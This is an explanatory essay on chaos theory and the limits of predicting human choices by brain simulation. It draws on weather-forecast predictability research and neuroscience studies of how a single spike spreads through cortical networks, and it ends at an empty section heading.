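# Chaos and the Prediction of Human Behaviour by Simulation

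## What predicting a person by simulation would mean

Predicting a person by simulation means recording the condition of her brain in great detail, loading the record into a computer model, and running the model faster than the brain runs to see what she will do. Nobody can yet do this for a human being. The idea still matters because philosophers build thought experiments around beings who know in advance what people will choose, and because anyone who could foresee a person's every response would have considerable power over her. Chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny errors grow until a forecast is worthless, gives a reason to doubt that such foresight is possible.

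Suppose a woman named Ruth has two job offers, one in her own city and a better-paid one abroad. Both employers want her answer at noon tomorrow. At midnight a machine scans her brain, and a simulator, meaning the person or machine that runs the calculation, has until morning to predict which job she will accept.

The scan is meant to capture the *state* of her brain, meaning everything about it at one moment that its future depends on. The sequence of states her brain passes through during the night is its *trajectory*. A *simulation* starts from a description of a state and computes a trajectory by applying, step by step, rules for how one state gives way to the next. The aim is for this trajectory to stay close enough to the real one, for long enough, to end in the same choice. It may fail to do so if either the rules or the description of the starting state is slightly wrong.

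### Determinism and predictability

Whether Ruth's choice is already settled at midnight is a separate question from whether a simulator could find it out. The first question concerns determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines as holding if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go thereafter. The second concerns predictability, which is whether a person or machine inside the world, with limited instruments and limited time, can work out the answer before the event happens.

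Determinism and predictability can each exist without the other. Ruth's choice might follow strictly from the state of the world at midnight even if nobody could measure that state well enough, or calculate fast enough, to predict it. And parts of a world that is not deterministic could still be easy to forecast. If Ruth loathes the idea of moving abroad, a few random events among the molecules of her brain will not make her go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for human beings and other finite agents, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". So a proof that nobody can predict Ruth's choice would not show that it is undetermined, let alone free.

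Even in a deterministic world, the state of Ruth's brain alone does not fix what she does. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only a day or so before it reached her, so a complete account of the solar system a month earlier would have left it out. Predicting what she did from that time would have required the state of everything within a light-month of her. Similarly, what Ruth does at noon depends on everything within twelve light-hours of her at midnight, which is nearly three times as far away as Neptune. In practice, a phone call from her sister at breakfast matters more than starlight. A simulator must either model Ruth's surroundings along with her brain or settle for a conditional forecast of what she will choose if the morning goes a certain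 way.

### Laplace's ideal predictor, and two replies

The best-known picture of perfect prediction comes from *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It describes an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every being at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse all of this. Such an intelligence would be certain of everything and could see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace applied this to people too, arguing that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it, and that to suppose it could choose differently in exactly similar circumstances is to suppose an effect without a cause.

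Laplace took astronomy as his model. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter the return of Halley's comet, and the comet came back in 1759, as expected. Laplace held that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. But he wrote that the human mind will always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he had described. He put the passage near the start of a book on probability because people must use probability instead.

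The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that no intelligence embedded in a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's whole future. Ruth's simulator needs to predict only one brain and its surroundings for twelve hours. But Laplace's description assumes exact data, and a real scan has errors. The accuracy of the prediction then depends on how much those errors grow. For a comet, a slightly wrong position today gives a slightly wrong position next year.

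In February 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out, in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, that in much of nature a small error about the present can spoil a prediction. The same causes may well produce the same effects, but this is of little use to a forecaster because exactly the same causes never recur. A forecaster needs *like* causes to produce like effects, and sometimes they do not. Maxwell called a system stable when an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small change in its later state, and unstable when such a change can make a finite difference in a finite time. An unstable system cannot be predicted from approximate knowledge of its present state. His examples of instability include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". He expected unstable points to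 be more common in more complex systems, and more numerous in human nature than in any lower organism.

Henri Poincaré (1908), in *Chance*, argued that even if we knew the laws of nature completely, we would still know the starting situation only approximately, and that in some systems a small error at the start becomes an enormous one at the end. A meteorologist may see that a cyclone is about to form but be unable to say where, because a tenth of a degree more or less at some point determines which districts it will ravage. If we spin a needle on a dial of a hundred alternating red and black sections, a change of one part in a thousand in the push may be enough to make it stop on black instead of red.

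How fast an error grows matters as much as the fact that it grows. Two of Poincaré's examples have very different rates of growth, although he does not dwell on the difference. If we have a minor planet's average daily motion wrong by a thousandth of a second of arc, its predicted position will be off by one second after three years and by a degree after ten thousand, because the error grows by the same amount each day. In a gas, a molecule that is slightly off course strikes the next one at a slightly different angle and leaves at a very different one. If each collision multiplies the deviation by some large number *A*, then *n* collisions multiply it by *Aⁿ*, and a molecule undergoes a great many collisions every second. An astronomer can tolerate the planet's steadily growing error for centuries, but the error in the gas soon makes any forecast useless, and halving the initial error hardly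 helps.

Maxwell and Poincaré described what is now called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, which means that two copies of a system that start in almost identical states will later be in very different ones. *Chaos* is irregular behaviour in a deterministic system that has this property and stays within a limited range of states. In a chaotic system, close trajectories separate exponentially on average, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. The system is still deterministic because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) stresses, its equations allow only one future for each exact state.

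Maxwell had not quite described chaos. *The Butterfly Effect* (Ghys, 2012) observes that a rock dropped from a mountaintop may end in either of two valleys depending on a tiny difference at the start, but its motion is not chaotic, since it rolls down and stops. Maxwell thought of life as mostly smooth, with an occasional watershed where an imperceptible nudge settles which way a person goes. If he was right, the simulator has trouble predicting Ruth only if she is at a watershed tonight. If her brain is fully chaotic, small errors grow nearly all the time, whether she is torn between the offers or asleep. Neither Maxwell nor Poincaré had the means to find out which picture is closer to the truth about brains.

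### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons, the brain cells that process information, work in large networks. One neuron influences another at a small junction called a synapse, where it releases chemicals called neurotransmitters that bind to receptors on the second cell and shift its internal voltage. Some synapses are excitatory and push the voltage up, while others are inhibitory and hold it down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a *spike* (or action potential), a brief electrical pulse that travels down the cell's long fibre, the axon, and causes the synapses at the far end to release neurotransmitters. The threshold matters for forecasting because a very small difference in voltage can determine whether a neuron sends a whole spike or none. Whether an extra spike's effects then die out or spread depends on the network.

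### Four things one might predict

"Predicting Ruth" could mean several things, and they are not equally hard.

1. The exact course of her brain activity: which neurons fire, and when, between midnight and noon. This is trajectory prediction in the strictest sense.
2. A single choice: whether she takes the job at home or the job abroad.
3. The probabilities of her choices: that she will take the job at home with a probability of, say, 70%. This is statistical prediction.
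4. Her lasting dispositions: that she is cautious with money, keeps her promises, and dislikes being far from her family.

A simulator who could predict a person's exact brain activity and surroundings could also predict the person's choice. But the simulation could get the brain activity wrong and still get the choice right, because a vast number of different firing patterns lead to the same signature on the same contract. The simulated spikes could be entirely out of step with the real ones by one in the morning, and the forecast for noon could still be right. Similarly, nobody could predict each bounce of the rock on its way down, but anyone could predict which valley it would end up in if it started well to one side of the ridge.

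Probabilities may still be predictable when a single outcome is not, and Poincaré's needle shows why. As the push gets slightly stronger, the result switches from red to black and back many times, and a push that leads to red is about as likely as the slightly stronger one that leads to the neighbouring black. This sensitivity makes a single spin unpredictable, but it also makes red and black each come up about half the time, whatever the player's habits. Weather forecasters use a similar idea when they run a model many times from slightly different starting states and announce a 30% chance of rain because it rained in 30% of the runs. Ruth's simulator could do the same with a few thousand slightly different copies of her scan.

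Statistical prediction has limits. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably over time, or depend on how the system started, so the odds are no easier to predict than the outcome. Poincaré also doubted that the laws of chance could be applied to juries and parliaments, because people in a group follow one another like sheep instead of deciding independently.

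A probability also depends on what the forecaster knows. Laplace describes three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white, and asks how likely a ball from the third urn is to be black. The answer is one in three for someone who knows nothing more, one in two for someone who knows that the first urn is white, and certainty for someone who knows that the first two are white. In the same way, a stranger, a close friend and someone with a scan of Ruth's brain might put the probability that she stays at home at 50%, 70% and 95%, and none of them need be making a mistake. If the best available figure is 95%, a simulator that picks the more likely job will be right nineteen times in twenty in cases like hers, which for most purposes amounts to predicting the choice. At 55%, it will be wrong nearly half the time. A limit on predicting single choices therefore matters most when a person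 is close to undecided.

Dispositions are the most robust of the four, and people have always used them to predict one another. Maxwell believed that unstable points are isolated and take up little of a life, so we can often predict the conduct of crowds by statistics, and that of individuals of "confirmed character" in the matters where their character is confirmed. He thought the close study of one person was the more perfect method in principle, and blamed its failures on our limited powers.

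### The claim to be tested

Chaos in the brain amplifies differences that are too small to measure, until they change what a person does. Some human behaviour is therefore unpredictable to any intelligence that obeys the laws of physics.

Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, think it likely that this holds for some important aspects of behaviour, though they say that the questions about the brain as a whole are partly unsolved. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) rejects as clearly false a stronger version, on which chaos would make all human behaviour unpredictable in the long run, since people do predict some of what others will do, even long in advance. The weaker version is harder to judge because several things have to be true together. The scan must contain some error that no instrument could remove. Ruth's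 brain must amplify that error before noon instead of averaging it away. And the amplified error must change the decision itself, not just the timing of the spikes that lead up to it.

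## How small errors grow until a forecast fails

How long a forecast of a chaotic system lasts depends on the error at the start, *d*₀, the rate at which errors grow, *L*, and the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, *D*. While the error is small it grows, on average, like money at compound interest. After a time *t* it has reached

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ exp(*Lt*)

where exp(*Lt*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *Lt*. The rate *L* is the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/*L*, is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The forecast fails at the time *T* when the error reaches *D*. Setting *D* = *d*₀ exp(*LT*) and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

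*T* = (1/*L*) ln(*D*/*d*₀)

Better measurement makes *d*₀ smaller, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. A tenfold improvement adds ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times to the horizon, and a million-fold improvement adds about 13.8. By contrast, the error for Poincaré's minor planet grows by the same amount each day, so a million-fold improvement would make the forecast last a million times as long. If Ruth's brain had a Lyapunov time of one second, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a million-fold better scan would extend the forecast by about 14 seconds, compared with the 43,200 seconds in twelve hours.

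### A pinball and a line of arithmetic

AI Impacts works out the prediction horizon for an idealised pinball table. Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction or loss of speed. Two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart hit its curved surface at points that face slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least *d* divided by the radius, and after reflection the balls' paths diverge at twice that angle. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2 × 5/2 × *d*, or 5*d*, apart. Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five.

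If the forecaster has the ball's position wrong by the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit a disk in the middle may miss it. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by ln(10⁶)/ln 5 bounces, which is fewer than nine.

Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a more exact position means a less exact velocity. For an 80-gram steel pinball moving at a metre per second, the principle by itself permits errors roughly ten million times smaller than an atom. AI Impacts cites the principle but treats the width of an atom as the best precision that physics allows, which is too pessimistic for an object this heavy. The finer precision would add only about ten predictable bounces, and the heat vibrations of the atoms in the ball and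 the disks would probably cancel much of that gain. The number of predictable bounces is small either way, which is one reason expert players keep the ball out of this part of the table.

A pocket calculator is enough to watch the same thing happen in the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. The map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

new *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one part in a million of the whole range.

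| Step | Run from 0.3 | Run from 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.000020 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.000454 |
| 12 | 0.554165 | 0.549720 | 0.004445 |
| 13 | 0.988265 | 0.990112 | 0.001847 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026440 |
| 18 | 0.106097 | 0.002092 | 0.104005 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.908660 |

For ten steps the runs are the same when rounded to two decimal places. By step 20 one is near the top of the range and the other near the bottom. The Lyapunov exponent of this map is ln 2 per step, so errors double on average with each step, and a starting difference a million times smaller would delay the separation by about 20 steps.

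### Where the formula stops working

The difference in the table also shrinks between steps 12 and 13. A single step of the map multiplies a small difference by 4(1 − 2*x*), ignoring the sign. This factor is almost four when *x* is near 0 or 1, and almost zero when *x* is near 0.5. Between 0.375 and 0.625 the map is locally stable, which means small errors shrink, and a long run lands in that range about one step in six. The exponent is an average over all this growth and shrinking, so a forecast that starts from a stable state can last longer than the formula's horizon, and one that starts from an unusually unstable state will fail early.

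The error also cannot grow indefinitely. Two runs of the map can never differ by more than 1, and in any bounded system the separation levels off once it is about as large as the range of states the system normally visits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaotic motion as stretching, which pulls neighbouring trajectories apart, combined with folding, which brings them back into the same limited region, so that some trajectories converge while others separate. Once the error has levelled off, the forecast is no better than a state picked at random from those the system usually visits.

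A system with many variables has many Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction in which an estimate of its state can be wrong. Errors in some directions die away, but almost any real error has some component in the fastest-growing direction. That component soon dominates, so the forecast horizon depends on the largest exponent. In a brain, as in any large system, a positive exponent means that some errors grow, but not necessarily errors in the quantities the forecaster cares about.

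### Noise, and errors in the model

So far the only error has been in the description of the starting state. Noise is different because it keeps arriving. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state perfectly, but a random disturbance of size *ε* nudges the system at every step, and errors double at every step. After *n* steps the earliest disturbance has doubled *n* − 1 times, the next one *n* − 2 times, and so on. At worst they add up to

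*ε*(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = *ε*(2ⁿ − 1)

which is almost exactly what a single starting error of size *ε* would have become. A perfect scan of a noisy chaotic system is thus worth little more than a scan with an error as large as one step's noise. In a stable system, where errors halve at each step, the same noise never adds up to more than 2*ε*, and the forecast survives. Chaos without noise would allow a forecast of any length to someone with sufficiently exact data. Chaos with noise imposes a horizon that no measurement of the present can extend.

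A forecast can also fail because the forecaster has the wrong rule. Suppose nature follows the logistic map with a multiplier of 4, and the forecaster knows the starting value, 0.3, exactly but uses a multiplier of 3.999. By step 11 the forecast is 0.75 and the true value is 0.17. A better scan would not have helped, because the starting value was already exact.

When the starting state is uncertain, forecasters usually run a model many times and forecast probabilities, as is done for weather. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this works only if the model is perfect. If the model's dynamics differ in form from the system's, which the paper calls structural model error, the runs spread out according to the wrong rule and the probabilities can mislead. It holds that in a nonlinear model even the slightest structural error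 compromises predictions meant to guide decisions. This supposed phenomenon is called the "hawkmoth effect", after the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitive dependence.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and various co-authors reject this, arguing that neither the mathematics of structural stability nor the worked example behind the claim reveals a threat to forecasts such as weather forecasts. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that these criticisms fail. They claim only that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its probability forecasts in principle. A model's dynamics are structurally unstable if an arbitrarily small change to the rule can change the kind of behaviour it produces. For example, the logistic map wanders irregularly with a multiplier of 3.82, but with 3.83 it settles into repeating three values,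 close to 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96.

The critics seem right that small structural errors need not ruin a forecast. Every weather model is structurally wrong, and forecasters still give useful odds of rain for the next few days. They know the odds are useful because they have checked them against thousands of outcomes. Ruth's simulator forecasts a single decision, about one contract at noon. Unless its makers have tested it on a great many earlier decisions, by her or by people like her, they have little reason to trust its 70% estimate.

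### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the chaotic system that people have most practice in forecasting. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

d*x*/d*t* = *σ*(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *rx* − *y* − *xz*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − *bz*

Here *x* measures how fast the fluid turns over, *y* and *z* describe how the temperature varies within it, and *σ*, *r* and *b* are constants. For suitable constants, the trajectory winds irregularly around two lobes without ever repeating, and two states that start almost together soon end up on different lobes. The horizon formula applies to this system, so better data always allow a longer forecast, but even a small extension requires much more accurate data.

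The real atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to waves that circle the planet. In 1969 Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that this may limit how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Errors grow fastest in the smallest motions, and once they have spoiled the forecast at one size they disturb motions of the next size up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors take five days to make the last step to the largest motions, and that each earlier step takes half as long as the one after it. Instruments that measure finer detail add more steps at the small end, but the total of 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days never exceeds ten. If every step took five days, each added step would extend the forecast by five days, without limit. Whether a finite limit exists therefore depends on how much faster the small motions are than the large ones.

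Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, using ICON, a German model that solves the equations of physics. They started sets of runs from nearly identical states and reduced the differences from the size of today's measurement uncertainty to a thousandth of it. Until the differences reached about a tenth of today's uncertainty, each reduction by the same factor extended the forecast by the same amount of time, as the formula implies. Below that, further reductions added less and less time, and the horizon levelled off at 12 or 13 days. Tiny errors grew very quickly where clouds release heat, then spread to larger motions. The runs all began on one summer day, and their 20 km grid was too coarse to show individual storm clouds, because finer runs of that length would have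 needed too much computing power. But the horizon also levelled off in coarser versions of the model.

The two-week estimate dates from 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model and extrapolated from that rate. Later physics-based models have given somewhat longer limits, about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim (2025) recount this history in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* and argue that the true limit is even longer.

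Vonich and Hakim's evidence comes from GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from records of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they worked backwards from the weather that followed to find the starting state from which GraphCast would have forecast it best. These adjusted states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. When they adjusted a smaller set against 32 days of later weather, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days. Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right start requires knowing the outcome. Beyond about 14 days, the adjustments also had to be so fine that the researchers needed to double the number of digits in the calculation. But the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce, so the method cannot simply have stored that weather in it. Vonich and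 Hakim conclude that errors in small motions may affect large ones only weakly.

The adjusted starts may instead have made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and adjusted the network's internal settings, which improved the forecasts about as much. Mixtures of the two corrections, in almost any proportion, did about as well. They therefore could not tell from a good fit to the past whether the start or the model had been wrong. They made some progress by accepting a change to the start only if it improved the forecasts of both networks, which narrowed the gap between their gains from 64% to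 10%.

Anyone who simulates a brain would face the same ambiguity. Engineers could tune Ruth's simulation until it reproduced everything she did yesterday and still have both her brain and its rules slightly wrong, with errors that happened to cancel that day but might not tomorrow.

Machine-learning models are also unreliable for estimating how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. In some of the models that Selz and Craig tested, tiny errors grew no faster than larger ones, which would imply that better data could extend forecasts forever. Others did show a limit, but it came from numerical noise, and in two of them the noise disappeared when the model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that produce a range of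 possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale errors.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing growth to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on another of Lorenz's systems, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, gave those variables a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the real one. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the real error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The networks trained only on the slow variables had learned the average effect of the fast variables, but not the errors that the fast variables amplify.

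Hassanzadeh and colleagues report a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, whose forecasts remain skilful for 9.3 days with daily steps but only 2.0 days with hourly steps. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with slow and fast variables, because the hourly model applies its imperfect rule 24 times as often. That experiment is also directly relevant to brains. Fast, chaotic small-scale activity does not by itself rule out a good forecast of slower, larger-scale activity, and leaving out the small scales may improve the forecast. But a model that leaves them out cannot be used to show how predictable the real system is, because it lacks the processes that would make it fail.

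The two-week limit on forecasting the atmosphere still stands, since the month-long reconstructions have not yet led to a month-long forecast. But they are a serious reason to doubt the exact figure, which comes from imperfect physics-based simulations.

### When averages outlast trajectories

A forecaster cannot predict the weather in London on a given day next July, but can predict that July will be warmer than January. The logistic map is similar. Knowing the starting value to six decimal places is not enough to predict where a run will be after a few dozen steps, but long runs from almost any start spread their values over the available range in the same pattern, with about 20% of steps below 0.1.

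Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine machine-learning weather models for two simulated years. Two of them, Aurora and SFNO, kept realistic seasons throughout, and runs that began from different random noise developed different weather. When the researchers gave Aurora the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June, its temperatures shifted to their June pattern within days. The date affected the averages far more than the starting weather did. Other models failed even to keep realistic seasons. Pangu-Weather drifted into a state without seasons, and FourCastNet's values grew uncontrollably within about ten days.

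Past the horizon, a forecast made from many runs describes only what the system usually does. A few thousand simulated copies of Ruth's brain may differ from one another as much as they can by breakfast. If they do, and no slower process preserves her preferences overnight, the copies will accept the job abroad about as often as Ruth would on any morning. The scan would then add nothing to what a friend could learn by knowing her for years. It helps only to the extent that something in her present state, such as a half-formed intention, lasts until noon.

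Averages can fail too, as Heninger and Johnson warned. They may shift, as when the multiplier in the logistic map drifts from 3.82 to 3.83 and wandering gives way to a cycle of three values. A record of past behaviour then describes a system that no longer exists. Averages can also depend on the starting state, if a system has several regimes and tends to stay in whichever it enters. Lehmann and colleagues cite the weather model NeuralGCM, which stayed stable for 40 simulated years from only 22 of 37 starting states. Close to the boundary between regimes, a tiny error determines which set of averages applies. Ruth's two jobs might be regimes of this sort, since each would bring its own friends, habits and worries. A forecaster who cannot tell which contract she will sign may only be able to work out separate odds, one set for each job, for what she will be doing on an ordinary Tuesday in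 five years' time.

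## How one extra spike spreads through a network of neurons

Neuroscientists can estimate how a single spike affects brain tissue by making a chosen neuron fire an extra one, repeating this many times, and comparing the surrounding activity with and without it. If one added spike changes fewer than one other spike on average, the disturbance dies out. If it changes more than one, the disturbance spreads, and the network's whole pattern of firing soon differs from what it would have been.

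London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated that one extra spike in an excitatory neuron in the barrel cortex of rats causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it contacts (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*). The barrel cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer that processes touch from the whiskers.

### From one spike to twenty-eight

The estimate is the number of neurons that one neuron contacts, multiplied by the chance that a single extra input makes a receiving neuron fire. Anatomists had put that number at between 1,000 and 2,000, so London and colleagues used 1,500. To find the chance of an extra spike, they recorded from 40 neurons in anaesthetised rats and injected brief pulses of current shaped like the current that arrives through a synapse. A single pulse had no visible effect, so they used many pulses and compared how often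 a neuron fired in the 5 milliseconds (ms) after a pulse with how often it fired without one. In one neuron, a pulse of 25 picoamps raised the probability of a spike by 0.004.

Across all 40 neurons, the probability of an extra spike rose in proportion to the electric charge injected, by 0.061 per picocoulomb. Earlier recordings from connected pairs of neurons suggest that a typical excitatory connection delivers about 0.31 picocoulombs. The chance of an extra spike in each neuron contacted is therefore 0.061 × 0.31, or about 0.019. With about 1,500 neurons contacted, one spike would cause about 28 extra spikes. The margin of error is plus or minus 13, so even the bottom of the range, 15, is far above one.

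If nothing limited the growth, one extra spike would become 17 million in five steps. In a real network, some of the neurons that receive extra input are inhibitory, and their extra spikes stop other neurons from firing. Extra and missing spikes then increasingly affect the same neurons, and their effects cancel. Eventually the difference from the same network without the extra spike levels off, as errors do in any bounded system.

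London and colleagues also tested the estimate directly. They triggered 13,000 single spikes across ten neurons while a 16-site probe recorded spikes from nearby neurons. If the figure of 28 was right, one spike should briefly raise a neighbouring neuron's firing rate by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. They measured an increase of 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second over the first 10 to 20 ms. This agreement matters because the figure of 28 rests on artificial pulses, a computer model of how real synaptic input compares with them, and connection counts from other laboratories.

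From the growth rate they worked out how much a neuron's voltage must vary for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. Imagine two copies of the network after the difference between them has levelled off. Of the *K* inputs to a neuron, suppose that *m* carry a spike in one copy but not in the other. Extra and missing spikes partly cancel, so their combined effect is only about √*m* times the effect of one. If *p* is the chance that one input changes the neuron's firing, the chance that this neuron differs between the copies is about √*m* × *p*. But the neuron is no different in kind from those that feed it, a fraction *m*/*K* of which differ. Setting the two equal gives

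√*m* = *Kp* ≈ 28

One input shifts the voltage by about 1 millivolt (mV), so this simple argument implies variations of about 28 mV, which is far too high. The argument leaves out correlations between neurons and the limit on how many spikes can change. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to between 2.2 and 4.5 mV.

London and colleagues call this variation noise because it carries no information about the stimulus. Much of it would count as chaos in the sense used here, since the network would amplify a single small difference even without any further random disturbance. London and colleagues also argue that the brain cannot rely on the exact timing of spikes. To time a spike to within 1 ms, a neuron's voltage would have to jump within 1 ms by twice the size of the variation. In their recordings, such jumps occurred about once every three hours per neuron. They conclude that the cortex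 probably uses a rate code, in which the average firing rate of many neurons carries the information.

The conclusion about coding is less certain than the finding about amplification. The University of Cambridge engineering exam *Control & Computation in Living Systems* (2025) reprints the article and includes a question on whether its argument about rate coding is sound. One reason for doubt is that large, fast jumps in voltage may be more common in awake animals, as London and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that precisely timed inputs to a neuron's branches can sometimes produce precisely timed spikes without a large jump in the cell body, though experimenters had shown this only in tissue outside the living brain.

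In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used a shaped laser beam to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake mice, and recorded 100 to 300 of the neurons around each one. In most trials the stimulated neuron fired one to seven extra spikes. Within 132 ms, about 15% of the other neurons fired more than before and fewer than 1% fired less. Earlier estimates had found that one spike affected under 1% of nearby neurons, and that inhibition was strong. The new figure is hard to compare with London's because it comes from short bursts of spikes and from an indirect signal, the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein. But it does suggest that the sensitivity is not a side effect of anaesthesia. Stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex can even move a whisker, according to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator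 detector*.

Ribeiro and colleagues could also use the activity of the other neurons alone to identify which of up to ten neurons they had stimulated, far more often than by guessing. Some of this information seems to last for about a tenth of a second, at least after a burst, although London and colleagues had argued that a network loses information about its past too quickly for its activity to show which spike was added.

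### A simulated circuit restarted from the same state

Researchers can easily return a simulated brain to an earlier state and run it again, which nobody can do with a living one. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They ran the model and saved its complete state, then restarted it twice from that state with different random numbers each time.

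The random numbers stand for noise inside the cells. Most of it comes from the synapses, where random molecular events determine whether an arriving spike releases any neurotransmitter. Between two neurons of one common type, a spike triggers release at each synapse about half the time in slices of brain tissue and perhaps one time in ten in the living brain. Synapses also occasionally release neurotransmitter without a spike.

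Within 20 ms, the average difference in a neuron's voltage between the two runs had passed half its final size. Nolte and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the first 40 ms and obtained time constants of 22.7 ms for the voltage difference and 11.5 ms for the loss of correlation between the voltages. After about 400 ms, they could no longer distinguish pairs of runs that had shared a starting state from pairs that had not. If Ruth's cortex resembles this model, even a perfect scan at midnight would be useless for predicting her individual spikes half a second later.

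It would be a mistake to use 22.7 ms as the Lyapunov time in the horizon formula, because the formula describes how a starting error grows and these runs had none. They separated because new noise kept entering at every synapse.

The curve also has the wrong shape. Nolte and colleagues fitted the similarity between the runs, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 roughly as exp(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the time constant. The difference between the runs is therefore

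difference = final difference × (1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*))

With *τ* at 22.7 ms, the difference reaches 59% of its final value after 20 ms. It grows fastest at the start and then slows, whereas a small error in a chaotic system grows slowly at first and then faster. The same pairs of runs also gave two time constants, one twice the other, but a system has only one largest Lyapunov exponent. Nolte and colleagues add that no single exponential describes the whole course of the separation. The time constants measure how quickly noise spoils a forecast made from a perfect scan, but we can't use them to calculate how much longer a forecast for a noiseless brain would last if the scan were a million times better.

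To find out whether the circuit is chaotic without noise, the researchers made the model deterministic by fixing its random numbers, then added a single spike in one neuron. The runs again diverged quickly, though not as fast as with noise. Even a current of one picoamp, applied to every neuron for a tenth of a millisecond, eventually made the runs diverge. It shifted most of the affected spikes by less than 0.05 ms, and the median time before any neuron gained or lost a spike was 257 ms, but the voltages ended up about as far apart as in the noisy runs.

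An extra spike uses up a random number at each synapse it reaches, which changes the outcome for every later spike there. The model might have looked chaotic for that reason alone, so Nolte and colleagues repeated the test with synapses that use no random numbers. The runs separated in a similar way.

To check whether the network was necessary, they also recorded every spike in one run and played the same spikes back to each neuron, so that a change in one neuron's voltage could not affect the others. An extra spike then caused only a small disturbance that soon faded. Noise still pushed the voltages apart, but less far than in the connected network. Synaptic noise causes most of the small differences, and the network enlarges them. Any other source of noise would have to shift a neuron's voltage by about 1 mV to make the voltages separate faster.

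The number of spikes each neuron fired in a second was steadier than their timing. For most neurons, the variance of this count was well below its average, whereas the two would have been equal if the spikes had come independently of one another, like clicks from a Geiger counter. So a forecaster might still predict roughly how often a given neuron would fire, even without being able to predict when.

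The model is based on data from two-week-old rats, and it lacks some sources of noise and most of the connections that a piece of cortex has with the rest of the brain. The result does not seem to depend on the size of the piece, because the separation was nearly as fast in the original circuit alone as when six similar circuits surrounded it, about 220,000 neurons in all. Nobody can repeat the restart in an animal, but in London's experiments a single spike was also enough to change the later pattern.

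### Why balanced networks are sensitive

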